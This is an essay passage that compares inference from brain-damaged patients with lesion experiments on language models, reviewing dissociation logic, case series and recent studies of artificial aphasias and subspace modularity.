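In one word problem about sheep, the damaged model wrote out the same steps as before and correctly found the three numbers 20, 80 and 160, but added them to get 220 instead of 260. It could write out its working, but still had to do this last addition in one step. The error resembles those of MW, who followed the right steps but used wrong products.

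Merullo and colleagues leave two explanations open. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with parts that it uses for little else. The second would fit Nikankin and colleagues' results, since a rule for answers between 150 and 180 is of little use outside arithmetic. Researchers could test the first by finding sums that never occur in OLMo's training text, which the model cannot have memorised. If the damage impairs its answers to those sums just as much, the loss of memorised sums does not explain the impairment.

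The result is also only a single dissociation. Exact sums may simply be easier to disrupt than logic, because a slight disturbance can change a digit and make the answer wrong.

### How far the likeness to patients goes

In both people and language models, wrong answers seem to come from competition between possible answers. GPT-J may answer 85 instead of 95 because it gives both numbers high scores, much as a person may answer 48 to 7 × 8. People and models also have more trouble with larger numbers.

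But the items that compete in people differ from those that compete in language models. MW's very uneven scores on neighbouring problems suggest that people store arithmetic facts at least partly separately. A unit in Llama3-8B that responds to answers between 150 and 180 contributes to thousands of sums, so damage to it should weaken all of them together, with no sharp difference between neighbouring sums. Even Haiku's 6 + 9 feature, the closest of these to a human arithmetic fact, is used for every pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9.

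Haiku's separate paths for size and last digit may also bring to mind the patients BOO, who lost multiplication facts but kept much of her sense of quantity, and MAR, who showed roughly the reverse. But the patients' damage affected different operations, whereas Haiku uses both paths for the same addition, so damage to either can make the answer wrong. An experimenter who scored answers only as right or wrong could see the same failure after both lesions. Telling the lesions apart would require checking whether the wrong answers had the right size or the right last digit.

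## Has inference from patients reached its limits?

When the journal *Cognitive Neuropsychology* began in 1984, studying people with brain damage was the main way to learn how the human brain supports thinking. New techniques for studying healthy brains have since drawn many researchers away, and the journal now publishes work that uses these techniques, according to Mahon and Costa's *Theoretical and methodological issues for twenty-first century cognitive neuropsychology* (2017). In a 2022 talk, *What is Cognitive Neuropsychology Good For?*, Alfonso Caramazza, one of the journal's two founders, asked what explained the field's "diminished status".

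Inference from patients may have reached its limits because the reasoning from patients to healthy minds is unsound, because informative patients are too rare, or because other methods now answer more questions. Only unsound reasoning would cast doubt on what the field has already found.

### Is the reasoning at fault?

In 2004 the psychologist Trevor Harley reviewed a handbook of cognitive neuropsychology under the title "Does cognitive neuropsychology have a future?" McGeer (2007), in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, cites him for the point that when a patient contradicts a theory, its supporters usually modify it, because they can always add an assumption that saves it. Supporters of the triangle model of reading did this when they proposed that some patients had relied little on meaning when reading before they became ill. Adding an assumption does no harm if researchers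 can test it, and they later tested this one by applying magnetic pulses to healthy readers.

Patterson and Plaut (2009), two of the triangle model's developers, made a broader attack in *Shallow Draughts Intoxicate the Brain*. They argued that decades of work had produced a catalogue of fascinating deficits but little understanding of how the brain carries out cognition. They blamed the habit of studying patients one at a time, the emphasis on dissociations, and box-and-arrow theories, which do not specify how the boxes work.

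Max Coltheart, the journal's other founder, replied in *Lessons From Cognitive Neuropsychology for Cognitive Science* (2010) that this might well be true but was not important, because the field's main aim is to learn about the mind. To support this view of the field's aim, he quoted leading researchers and analysed the topics of the journal's articles. His reply answers the complaint about the brain, but a poor method could mislead researchers about the mind too. Coltheart also cited reviews that credit the field with many discoveries about cognition, though these appeared in an anniversary issue that he and Caramazza had introduced. The complaint about diagrams concerns a style of theory that researchers can avoid while still studying patients, and Coltheart's own account of reading, for example, is a working computer program.

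Davies thinks Patterson and Plaut were wrong to describe the field as assuming that dissociations reveal the mind's organisation "unequivocally". He could find few cognitive neuropsychologists who clearly claimed this. Wernicke and Teuber did write of proof, but the field's later arguments don't depend on it. Kosslyn and Intriligator, also critics, accepted that patients' behaviour could in principle reveal how the mind processes information. They objected only that this was unlikely to succeed without other evidence.

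A more practical problem is that brain damage seldom abolishes one ability and leaves the rest intact. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, observe that a believer in modules can dismiss a mixed case as impure, while an opponent can count it as evidence against modules. Researchers can limit this freedom by stating in advance what pattern would count against their theory.

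### Was the patient unusual before the injury?

In *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, Goldberg (1995) suspected that many rare dissociations reflect the patient's earlier life. He used himself as an example. He grew up speaking Russian and moved to the United States as a young adult. When he was tired, he lost English words for household utensils but kept English scientific terms, while in Russian he mostly had the opposite problem. He had never learned the names of many flowers and fish in either language. If he had a stroke, researchers might find a striking dissociation that had little to do with the stroke.

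Goldberg compared general brain damage to a flood that covers the valleys of a landscape and spares the peaks. Suppose that, before any damage, one person can name 90% of plants and 50% of tools, and another can name 50% of plants and 90% of tools. If damage lowers every score by 40 points, the first person can name 50% of plants and 10% of tools, and the second can name 10% of plants and 50% of tools. Because their scores cross over, the two people pass Shallice's test for a double dissociation even though both suffered the same general loss.

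This objection is serious for dissociations between kinds of knowledge that vary widely among healthy people, but less so when nearly all healthy adults do well on both tasks. Few healthy adults are limited to repeating two digits, as KF was, and an unusual education would not lead someone to read "guilty" as "hangman".

Goldberg also distinguished showing that something exists from showing that it is common. He accepted that one case matters a great deal if scientists had believed it impossible. GR and KF were such cases, whose symptoms Marshall and Shallice had each called impossible. But one case does not show that most people's minds work the same way. Goldberg wanted evidence that a dissociation is common after damage to a particular part of the brain, or support from another source.

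Researchers can find out how common a dissociation is by counting the patients who show it. Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011), in *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies*, describe a study that began with 50 people who had Broca's aphasia, a disorder that mainly affects speech production. An earlier paper had reported that such patients were worse at the past tense of regular verbs than of irregular ones. Only ten of the 50 showed this pattern, so it was too common to dismiss as a fluke but not typical of the disorder.

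### What have patients shown that healthy people had not?

A man known as MK sometimes called a picture of a bear "beer". He made such errors on words with irregular spellings, which suggests that they were not simple slips between similar words. As Nickels, Howard and Best (2012) explain in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, the psychologists who studied him concluded that he had found the word's spelling and then pronounced it by rule, as if "bear" rhymed with "fear". If so, a speaker can reach a spoken word through its spelling without seeing any print. Healthy speakers would rarely reveal this, because they can retrieve the pronunciation directly.

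Patients also revealed the importance of the temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe. In 1975 Elizabeth Warrington described three people who probably had semantic dementia, which begins in the front of the temporal lobes. They lost specific details about objects and words first and general categories last. According to *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* (Silveri, 2025), strokes tend to spare the left temporal pole because of its blood supply, and researchers only recently added it to the brain's language network, based on evidence from diseases like this one.

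Paulesu and colleagues make a similar claim about JB, the woman whose digit span stayed very short for decades. They argue that researchers studying only healthy people would have found it hard to establish that there is a separate short-term memory system for words. In healthy people the system works alongside the rest of language, so its activity on a scan does not show what would happen without it.

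### One patient or many?

In 1986 Caramazza argued that averaging patients' scores produces "meaningless entities" unless the patients' damage is the same in every relevant respect. Davies explains that researchers can reasonably average healthy people's results if those people share one cognitive architecture. But two patients with the same diagnosis may have lost different components of it. If half of a group has lost only reading and the other half only writing, the averages make it look as if every patient has partly lost both, when each has lost only one.

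Researchers can find out whether patients have the same damage only by testing each one thoroughly. In 1993 Michael McCloskey asked what they would gain by combining the results after that. Schwartz and Dell, in *Case series investigations in cognitive neuropsychology* (2010), answered that some patterns are visible only across patients. In a *case series*, researchers give many related patients the same tests, keep each person's scores separate, and try to explain why they differ. Here is an invented example:

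| Patient | Understanding words | Reading irregular words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% |
| B | 70% | 75% |
| C | 50% | 60% |
| D | 30% | 45% |
| E | 10% | 30% |
| F | 20% | 90% |

The averages, 45% for understanding and 65% for reading, do not show how the two are related. A researcher who studied only D would find two impairments but could not tell whether they were connected. Studying only F would show that someone can read irregular words well with very little understanding, but not whether this is unusual.

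Across patients A to E in the series, reading scores fall by 15 points for every 20-point fall in understanding. On this trend, F should read about 38% of the words. But even a perfect trend would not show that poor understanding causes poor reading, because a disease that spreads between neighbouring areas of the brain could impair both abilities together.

Dell's model of naming predicts one such trend. A patient who says "mat" for "cat" may have selected the wrong word, or selected "cat" and got a sound wrong. In the model, only nouns compete to name an object, so a wrongly selected word must be a noun, but an error of sound can also produce other words, such as "sat". Wrong selections should make up more of these errors, and so more of the errors should be nouns, in patients whose connections between words and sounds (*p*) are strong relative to those between meanings and words (*s*).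 Among 94 patients, the proportion of nouns did rise with *p* − *s*, a trend that no single patient could have shown.

The same study also shows why exceptions need to be examined individually. Nine patients made almost exclusively semantic errors, which the model cannot easily produce. Further tests showed that some of them had damaged knowledge of meaning, which the model does not simulate. This omission and another simplification in the model could explain all but three of the nine cases. Schwartz and Dell accept that these three may be evidence against the model's assumption that activation flows back from sounds to words as strongly as it flows forward.

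Case series can also refute theories. An earlier version of Dell's model implied that patients who make proportionally more semantic errors should also produce more real words when they get sounds wrong. Nickels and Howard looked for this relationship across a series of patients in 1995 and did not find it.

### How the choice of patients can mislead

A case series can mislead if researchers choose the patients badly. In 2006 Jenni Crisp and Matthew Lambon Ralph tested 12 people with phonological or deep dyslexia. Those who had more trouble with speech sounds also read invented words less well, and Crisp and Lambon Ralph concluded that the trouble with sounds caused the reading problem. But Nickels and colleagues describe a man, HB, who read invented words with normal speed and accuracy even though he was severely impaired at repeating them and at separating the sounds in them.

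HB could not have been in the series, because Crisp and Lambon Ralph had selected people who read badly. To test whether trouble with sounds causes poor reading, researchers need to select people who have that trouble, however well they read. HB's case alone refutes the claim that such trouble always impairs the reading of invented words, though it may still do so in most people.

Studying a patient alone can mislead researchers in a different way. JH read invented words poorly but did not have the expected difficulty with speech sounds, which also seemed to contradict the theory. Lambon Ralph and colleagues point out that JH scored 58% on one standard list of invented words, equalling the best score in the series of 12, in which eight people scored below 33%. JH may therefore have had a mild form of the disorder, with a difficulty in speech sounds that was also mild and so hard to detect.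 Researchers could have checked this if JH had taken all the same tests as the others.

### Can facts about the brain decide between theories of the mind?

In 1988 Shallice used the term "ultra-cognitive neuropsychology" for the view that researchers should study individual patients and ignore the brain. He rejected this view, but Coltheart adopted the label. Coltheart compares the brain to computer hardware, which reveals little about the software that runs on it.

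Coltheart also makes a more precise argument. Suppose that one theory has a single system for two tasks and another has two systems, and that brain scans show activity in different places during the two tasks. Coltheart argues that this result does not support the two-system theory, though most people would think it does. The theory does not specify where the systems are, so activity in the same place would have been just as compatible with it.

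Davies replies that this argument would also rule out evidence from patients. A theory with two systems does not by itself predict that any patient will lose only one of them, because the two could be so intermingled in the brain that every injury damages both. Researchers who rely on dissociations already assume that separate systems are often in separate parts of the brain, and this assumption makes scans relevant too.

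In Davies's invented example, scans showing that two patients had damage in different places roughly doubled the support for two systems. But if the two systems were as likely to have swapped places between the patients as to be in the same places, the scans would add no support.

McGeer objects that many combinations of architecture and damage can produce the same behaviour, so a theorist can propose either a simple architecture with complicated damage or a complicated architecture with simple damage. Coltheart argues that researchers must know what the mind's components are before they can look for them in the brain. McGeer accepts that a full explanation has to identify the components, but denies that researchers must do this before looking in the brain.

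Caramazza took a milder position than Coltheart, holding that brain evidence could be useful but that behaviour was enough. McGeer answers that researchers need assumptions such as transparency to interpret the behaviour, and that brain evidence can help test those assumptions.

Davies and McGeer show that brain evidence can matter, but not that it has often settled a dispute. *The evolution of cognitive models* describes a debate in 2006 over whether brain imaging had ever helped to decide between two cognitive theories. Several researchers offered examples, but Coltheart argued, as Harley had before him, that imaging had never done so. In the dispute over reading, scans of two patients counted against one proposed location for the store of whole words, but the theory could still be right if the store is somewhere else. Brain evidence is most useful when theorists commit to a location in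 advance.

### Rare patients and newer methods

Informative patients are often rare. If three in every 94 people with aphasia have an unexplained pattern of naming errors, a researcher would have to test about 93 people for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Stroke damage also follows the blood supply rather than the boundaries between mental functions, and no two strokes damage exactly the same tissue.

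Silveri recommends studying degenerative diseases as a partial solution. These diseases tend to spread through particular brain networks, so people with the same disease have more similar damage and are easier to study as a series. She argues that impairments that regularly occur together in such a disease are unlikely to do so by accident. But a disease could also regularly damage two separate components because they are connected, so a reliable association would not show that the two abilities share a component. The damage also varies among people with the same disease. In semantic dementia, damage mainly on the left impairs naming and understanding words, while damage mainly on the right impairs recognizing faces.

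Researchers can also make better use of the patients they have. Lambon Ralph and colleagues recall that when the field was small, everyone in it could recognize a case from the patient's initials. There are now too many cases for anyone to remember, and researchers have often used different tests, so it can be hard to tell whether two reports disagree. The psychologist Eleanor Saffran, who had published many single-case studies, worried that an endless series of them would never form a coherent whole. Giving every patient some of the same tests would make cases easier to compare and combine, and researchers could still study unusual patients in more depth.

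Better brain scans have made larger studies of damage possible. In 2009 Schwartz and colleagues compared naming errors with brain scans, point by point, in 64 people with aphasia. After allowing for poor understanding, they found that semantic errors were associated with damage to the left anterior temporal lobe. Researchers still need to examine the exceptions in large studies. Nickels and colleagues caution that a single patient who makes semantic errors without this damage would show that it is not necessary for them.

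Brain stimulation lets researchers measure the same person before and after the disturbance, which is almost never possible with patients. This largely removes Goldberg's worry about unusual brains. But stimulation is mild and brief, and it cannot easily reach deep areas. It usually changes speed or accuracy only slightly, whereas GR was still making revealing errors some twenty years after a bullet injured his brain.

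Silveri wrote in August 2025 that patients should take priority over imaging in research on how mind and brain are related, although some of her colleagues think the single-case approach is in decline. Guiral (2026), in *Systemic neuropsychology*, develops an older Russian tradition in which a mental function is a network that can reorganise itself and still achieve the same result. On this view, a symptom reflects a change in the whole system rather than the loss of one part. Guiral offers a mathematical framework for this idea but reports no new patients whose symptoms would favour it over a theory with separate components.

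## Do lesions in language models reveal modules?

An experimenter can choose, repeat and undo a lesion in a language model, which is impossible with a stroke. They can also make control lesions that remove the same number of connections at random. If random damage causes the same symptoms, those symptoms are weak evidence about the part the experimenter chose.

The experimenter still has to decide what counts as a part. A part might be a layer, a type of connection, a single unit, or a pattern of activity spread across many units. Studies that used different definitions have reached different conclusions about whether language models contain modules.

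### Symptoms in small models

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five models with about a billion weights each. Each lesion zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one of seven groups within a single layer. Four of the groups belong to the attention heads. The query and key weights determine which earlier words a head draws on, and the other two groups determine what information it brings from them. The remaining three, gate, up and down, make up the feed-forward block.

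The damaged models answered 20 prompts, such as "Tell me about your first job" and "Do you cut grass with an axe?" Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 112,426 answers for 21 symptoms of aphasia that can appear in text. Roll and colleagues applied the same method to 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The mix of symptoms also differed. Feed-forward damage made answers vaguer, more formulaic and more likely to drift off the topic, while attention damage caused relatively more trouble with fluency and the form of words. To measure the overall difference, Roll and colleagues compared the rates of all 21 symptoms:

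distance = √(sum of the squared differences between the rates)

The distance was 3.7 percentage points, about as much as the symptoms changed from one level of severity to the next. Of the 35 ways to divide the seven groups of weights into a set of three and a set of four, the division between feed-forward and attention weights gave the largest distance. But a classifier identified the type of lesion from a single set of symptom rates, in a model it had not seen before, only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

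This is not a double dissociation, because the eight largest differences between individual symptoms were all in the direction of more symptoms after feed-forward damage. The differences could therefore be a resource artefact, especially as feed-forward lesions disturbed one model's internal activity about twice as much as lesions to the key weights did. To address this, Roll and colleagues paired 96 feed-forward lesions with attention lesions that changed the model's predictions and internal activity by nearly the same amount. Symptom rates still differed by 27 points in a typical pair.

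But two lesions of the same kind can also have quite different effects. In a smaller test with ten symptoms, removing a different random 75% of the same weights changed the symptom rates by 13.5 points on average. Lesions to key weights and lesions to feed-forward weights differed by 17.3 points, so much of the difference between any two lesions may be due to chance.

The control lesions showed that counting only the symptoms on the checklist can miss the most obvious effect of damage. When Roll and colleagues removed all the key weights from the first 13 layers of one model, its answers shrank to about a tenth of their normal length. Removing the same number of weights at random had no effect on length. But the share of answers with at least one symptom was similar, at 80% after the targeted lesion and 83% after the random ones.

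Symptoms also depended on the depth of the lesion. Problems with meaning and grammar were most common after damage to early layers, while problems with fluency and word form peaked after damage about 60% of the way through the model. Damage beyond 70% had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that later layers may put content into words, because these layers are closer to the output. But the researchers scaled each symptom to its own peak, and each word-form symptom appeared in only 0.2% of answers on average, so the position of the word-form peak is uncertain.

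Roll and colleagues detected symptoms in a model with seven billion weights only when they damaged several layers at once. Removing 25% of the gate weights then caused repetitive loops in 41% of answers, while removing the same share of the key weights caused them in 2%. Damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, but this doesn't show that the layer does nothing. Bullinaria had likewise found that any one part matters less as a network grows, and self-repair may hide some of the damage.

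### How the symptoms differ from human aphasia

Roll and colleagues also compared stories told by people, most of whom had aphasia, with the models' answers to similar open-ended prompts. The table gives the average rate of the symptoms in each category:

| Type of symptom | People | Damaged models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
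| Fluency | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Word form | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Repetition, stock phrases, drifting off topic | 14.2% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

The damaged models mostly repeated themselves or wandered off topic, but the intact models did so almost as often. One reason is that Roll and colleagues had the models always output the most likely next word, which can make a small model loop. When they let one model output less likely words too and penalised repetition, the loops disappeared, even after damage to the gate weights.

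Speech-language pathologists examined 306 human texts and 255 texts from models. They found 33 pairs of symptoms that tended to occur together in the human texts, but only three in the models' texts. Fifty of the human texts matched a classical type of aphasia, but none of the models' texts did.

Finding the lesion that most closely matches a disorder is weak evidence that the lesion has reproduced it. In one of the more promising comparisons, symptoms after damage to the key weights varied in much the same way as those of people with anomic aphasia, who mainly have trouble finding words. The similarity was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. However, key-weight damage was also the closest match for people without aphasia, at 0.70.

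### Can a lesion give a model Broca's aphasia?

Two studies led by Yifan Wang reached a more positive conclusion. They used OLMoE, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each of its layers has 64 small feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router selects eight of them for each token. If the experts specialise, they might be like brain regions that a stroke can damage separately.

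Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, overwrote the 1,024 experts with random weights one at a time, testing the model and then restoring the expert each time. They looked for experts needed for grammar, whose loss might produce output like the halting, ungrammatical speech of Broca's aphasia, and experts needed for meaning, whose loss might produce output like the fluent but empty speech of Wernicke's aphasia.

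Damage to 551 of the experts lowered the score for meaning, and damage to 1,020 lowered the score for grammar. Only four experts could be damaged without lowering the grammar score, so at least 547 of the 551 that mattered for meaning also mattered for grammar. Many of the effects were tiny, but four other experts were among the 15 most important for both abilities. Wang and colleagues left these four out of their larger lesions to make the impairments more specific.

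They then damaged the 10% of experts most important for each ability. The grammar lesion reduced accuracy on grammar from 75% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%, and the meaning lesion reduced the correlation between the model's judgements of meaning and people's from 0.57 to 0.11. But they didn't report how either lesion affected the other ability. A double dissociation requires both tests after both lesions, because otherwise each lesion might have damaged language in general.

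After the damage, Wang and colleagues trained the intact experts on everyday conversations, and accuracy on grammar partly recovered, to 65%. Training on sentences like those in the grammar test raised it to 99%, far above the original 75%, so this training probably taught the model to do the test instead of restoring what it had lost.

In the follow-up, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) chose the lesions differently. They trained one copy of the model on speech from people with Broca's aphasia and another on speech from people with Wernicke's aphasia, and noted which experts contributed most to the learning. They then damaged up to 2% of the experts in the original model and gave it a written version of a standard aphasia test. They repeated this with OLMo, a similar model without experts, damaging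 small groups of units instead.

Targeted lesions lowered the test score more than random lesions of the same size. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion also lowered it more than the Broca lesion. But the main result is a single overall score, which can show that one lesion is worse than another but not that they impair different abilities. Random lesions are a weak control, because the experts that contribute most to learning from patients' speech may be important for learning from any speech. A better control would damage the experts that contribute most to learning from healthy speakers.

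The models' sample answers are more suggestive. Asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with a Broca lesion answered only "Yes", while OLMo with a Wernicke lesion replied "You are not an AI model." Researchers could test whether such differences are typical by having people sort a large sample of answers without knowing which lesion each model had.

### From a model's errors to a map of the brain

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tried to relate damage in language models to damage in the brain. They used data from 214 stroke patients to build a formula that predicts the damage in 24 brain regions from the mix of errors a patient makes in naming pictures. They then damaged LLaVA, the model that Yang and colleagues had used to study naming, and put its errors into the formula to map the brain damage that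 a patient with those errors would be likely to have.

To check each map, they averaged the actual brain damage of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's. The map resembled this average more than it resembled the average for five random patients in 67% of 1,987 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 68% for a task in which the model completed sentences.

This is much weaker evidence about LLaVA than it seems. The formula had learned from these same patients which damage goes with which errors. If it works at all, it should turn any human-like mix of errors, even an invented one, into a map that resembles the brains of patients with similar errors. The comparison therefore tests the formula more than the model. A useful control would be to give the formula invented mixes of errors and check whether they also succeed in about two-thirds of cases.

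The maps also placed errors of meaning and errors of sound in different brain pathways, as studies of patients do. Fridriksson and colleagues warn that this division may come from the patients' data rather than from how the model is organised.

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared models with the brain more directly in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They used the activity of six multilingual models to predict the brain activity of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Removing 1% of the weights that mattered for all three languages reduced prediction accuracy by 60%, more than random lesions did. Removing weights that mattered mainly for one language selectively weakened the predictions for native speakers of that language.

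The shared lesion left one of the models almost unable to predict text, so its large effect is not surprising. The selective effects are more informative because they suggest that the models have some components specific to each language. The shared weights were scattered across every layer, so a set of connections can have a distinctive role without being in one place.

### Functions that share every unit

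Two functions might even use all the same units and still be separable. To see how, suppose that a network has only two units and has to keep track of two numbers, A and B. Each unit carries a mixture of both:

unit 1 = A + B

unit 2 = A − B

If A is 6 and B is 2, unit 1 has an activity of 8 and unit 2 has an activity of 4. Later parts of the network can recover A by taking half the sum of the two activities, and B by taking half the difference. Setting unit 1 to zero changes A to 2 and B to −2, and setting unit 2 to zero changes both to 4. Either lesion makes both numbers wrong, so an experimenter who damaged only single units would find no modules.

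The experimenter could instead plot the two units' activities against each other and rotate the axes by 45 degrees. Both activities rise together along one new axis, and only A affects the position along it. One activity rises as the other falls along the second axis, where only B affects the position. To remove B, the experimenter sets both units to their average, 6, which leaves A at 6 and B at 0. To remove A, the experimenter subtracts this average from both units, which gives 2 and −2 and leaves A at 0 and B at 2. The result is a double dissociation, even though both lesions change both units.

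Each new axis is a very small *subspace*, a set of directions in a network's activity that may involve all of its units. Rotating the axes does not always separate A from B. Suppose that unit 1 carries A + B and unit 2 carries only B. The directions for A and B are now 45 degrees apart, so separating them requires slanted axes rather than axes at right angles. Subtracting unit 2's activity from both units removes B and preserves A, while setting unit 1 equal to unit 2 removes A and preserves B.

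*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses these cases to define three levels of modularity. A network has *unit-level modularity* if its functions depend on different units, *orthogonal modularity* if rotating the axes separates them, and *linear modularity* if some combination of rotating, stretching and slanting the axes separates them. A network that is modular at a stricter level is also modular at the looser ones.

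They tested this in networks of 256 units that had learned 11 simple tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a signal, and another was to pick the stronger of two signals. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues had found that such networks develop specialised units if the units' output is never negative (softplus), but not if it ranges from −1 to 1 (tanh).

For each pair of tasks, Saha and colleagues trained a program to find one subspace with enough information for the first task and another with enough for the second. They then set the activity in one subspace to zero at every step and tested the network on both tasks. They measured the result with a double dissociation index:

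index = smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss

An intended loss is the fall in accuracy on the task that the subspace is supposed to serve, and an unintended loss is the fall on the other task. If the answer is negative, the index is zero. For the two tasks above, the results were:

| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
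| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, removing the most specialised units also harmed performance on the other task. A computer search for a better division of the units raised the index only to 0.08. The subspaces revealed a double dissociation that no division of the units did.

### Did the search create the modules?

The program searched for subspaces that could serve the two tasks separately, so it might find them in any network. However, it did not optimize directly for a double dissociation. Two subspaces can each contain enough information for one task and still share much of it, in which case removing either would harm both tasks or neither. Saha and colleagues also measured the losses on new trials.

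But they did use a rough measure of the dissociation to choose among versions of the subspaces saved during training. The figure of 0.47 is also the best result from several subspace sizes and limits on stretching. Reporting the best of many settings tends to overestimate the effect, and new trials do not fully correct for this.

The comparisons with other pairs of tasks are more convincing because they allowed the same choice of settings. When two tasks shared their main computation, such as picking the stronger signal with and without a delay, the best index was only 0.05 in softplus networks and close to zero in tanh networks. The search therefore doesn't produce a double dissociation for every pair.

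Ten other tanh networks provided a stricter test. They saw motion and colour together and had to judge one or the other. Their average accuracies were:

| Removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything outside the two subspaces | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses average 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones 3.6 and 2.6, giving an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. This is a large effect, since guessing gives 50% and the index could hardly exceed 0.37. Rotation alone produced almost no dissociation in these networks.

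Saha and colleagues then tried 100 random sets of axes for each network, with the same amount of stretching as the axes they had found. The average index was 0.0009. When they repeated the search with the correct answers shuffled, the average was 0.01, compared with 0.26 for the real search. This is strong evidence that the structure was in the networks and was not produced by the search.

It is less clear that each subspace is a separate process. A network must represent both motion and colour to judge them, so erasing information about motion is bound to harm judgements of motion. The two subspaces might therefore hold different information that one shared process uses. The last row of the table supports a mix of separate and shared components, because the rest of the network's activity contributed about equally to both tasks.

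### Finding information is not the same as removing it

Saha and colleagues also looked for subspaces in larger vision and language models. In the language models, they trained one subspace to treat paraphrases as similar and another to do the same for sentences with the same grammar but different words. They then checked which sentences were closest to each new sentence in each subspace.

In GPT-2 XL, the meaning subspace found 95% fewer grammatical matches than the grammar subspace. The grammar subspace found 79% fewer matches in meaning than the meaning subspace. When the method was limited to sorting units into two groups, both groups did equally well. Most of the vision models showed a similar pattern for the content and artistic style of pictures, but the ResNet family did not. Shuffling the content and style labels made the difference disappear.

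These results show that a simple transformation can separate the two kinds of information in a model's activity. They do not show that the model uses the two subspaces for different purposes, because Saha and colleagues did not remove either subspace and test the model's behaviour. They describe such a test as a natural next step.

In their own smaller networks, they used an older method to find one direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal well and another that did the same for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Each direction carried the information, but the network did not depend on it to make its decision. The same could be true of the grammar subspace in GPT-2 XL.

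### Single neurons and broad functions

The usual argument against modules in language models is that single units, often called neurons, respond to mixtures of features. Saha and colleagues answer that functions can be separable even when no neuron is specialised.

Conversely, a neuron could have one job without belonging to one broad function. A neuron that responds to a particular concept could help a model to understand a sentence and to choose a grammatical continuation. Similarly, each transistor in the processor that ran Donkey Kong had a simple job, but none was specific to the game. A division into grammar and meaning may be too coarse to match the jobs of individual neurons.

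The sign of a neuron's activity could matter for lesions too. If a neuron signals one concept when its activity is positive and another when it is negative, setting the activity to zero removes both signals. An experimenter might then conclude that the two concepts depend on the same mechanism, when they only have a neuron in common. It would be better to remove the positive and negative activity separately and measure the effect of each.

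### When does a dissociation support a module?

A lesion study of a network supports two modules only if the experimenter tests both abilities after each lesion and finds that one lesion does more harm to the first ability while the other does more harm to the second. The chosen lesions should be compared with random lesions that are the same size and disturb the network as much. Otherwise, the experimenter may only have found the parts that matter most for everything. The experimenter should also choose which parts to lesion without looking at the final test, and check that the same search doesn't find modules when the labels are random or the two abilities overlap.

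By this standard, the best evidence comes from the small networks that Saha and colleagues trained on simple tasks. Roll and colleagues found a reliable difference between attention and feed-forward damage, but no crossover. In their two studies, Wang and colleagues may have found parts that are especially important for grammar or meaning, but they did not publish the comparisons needed to show that the parts are separate.

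Experimenters can strengthen the case for a module by replacing a part's activity as well as removing it. In GPT-2 XL, they could record the activity in the grammar subspace during one sentence and insert it while the model processes another. If the subspace serves grammar, the model should continue with the grammar of the first sentence and the meaning of the second. Replacing activity would also be less likely than a lesion to put the model into an unnatural state.

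A claim about modules also has to specify a level of description. The motion and colour networks have no modules at the level of units but do have them at the level of linear subspaces. Stroke damage could not reveal subspace modules, because it destroys cells and cannot erase one pattern of activity while preserving another in the same cells. A double dissociation between patients is therefore more likely if the two abilities depend at least partly on different cells. Even if no patient ever shows one, the abilities could still occupy separate subspaces. Similarly, grammar and word meaning could occupy separate subspaces even though brain scans have not found places in the brain's language areas that reliably respond to grammar but not to word meaning.
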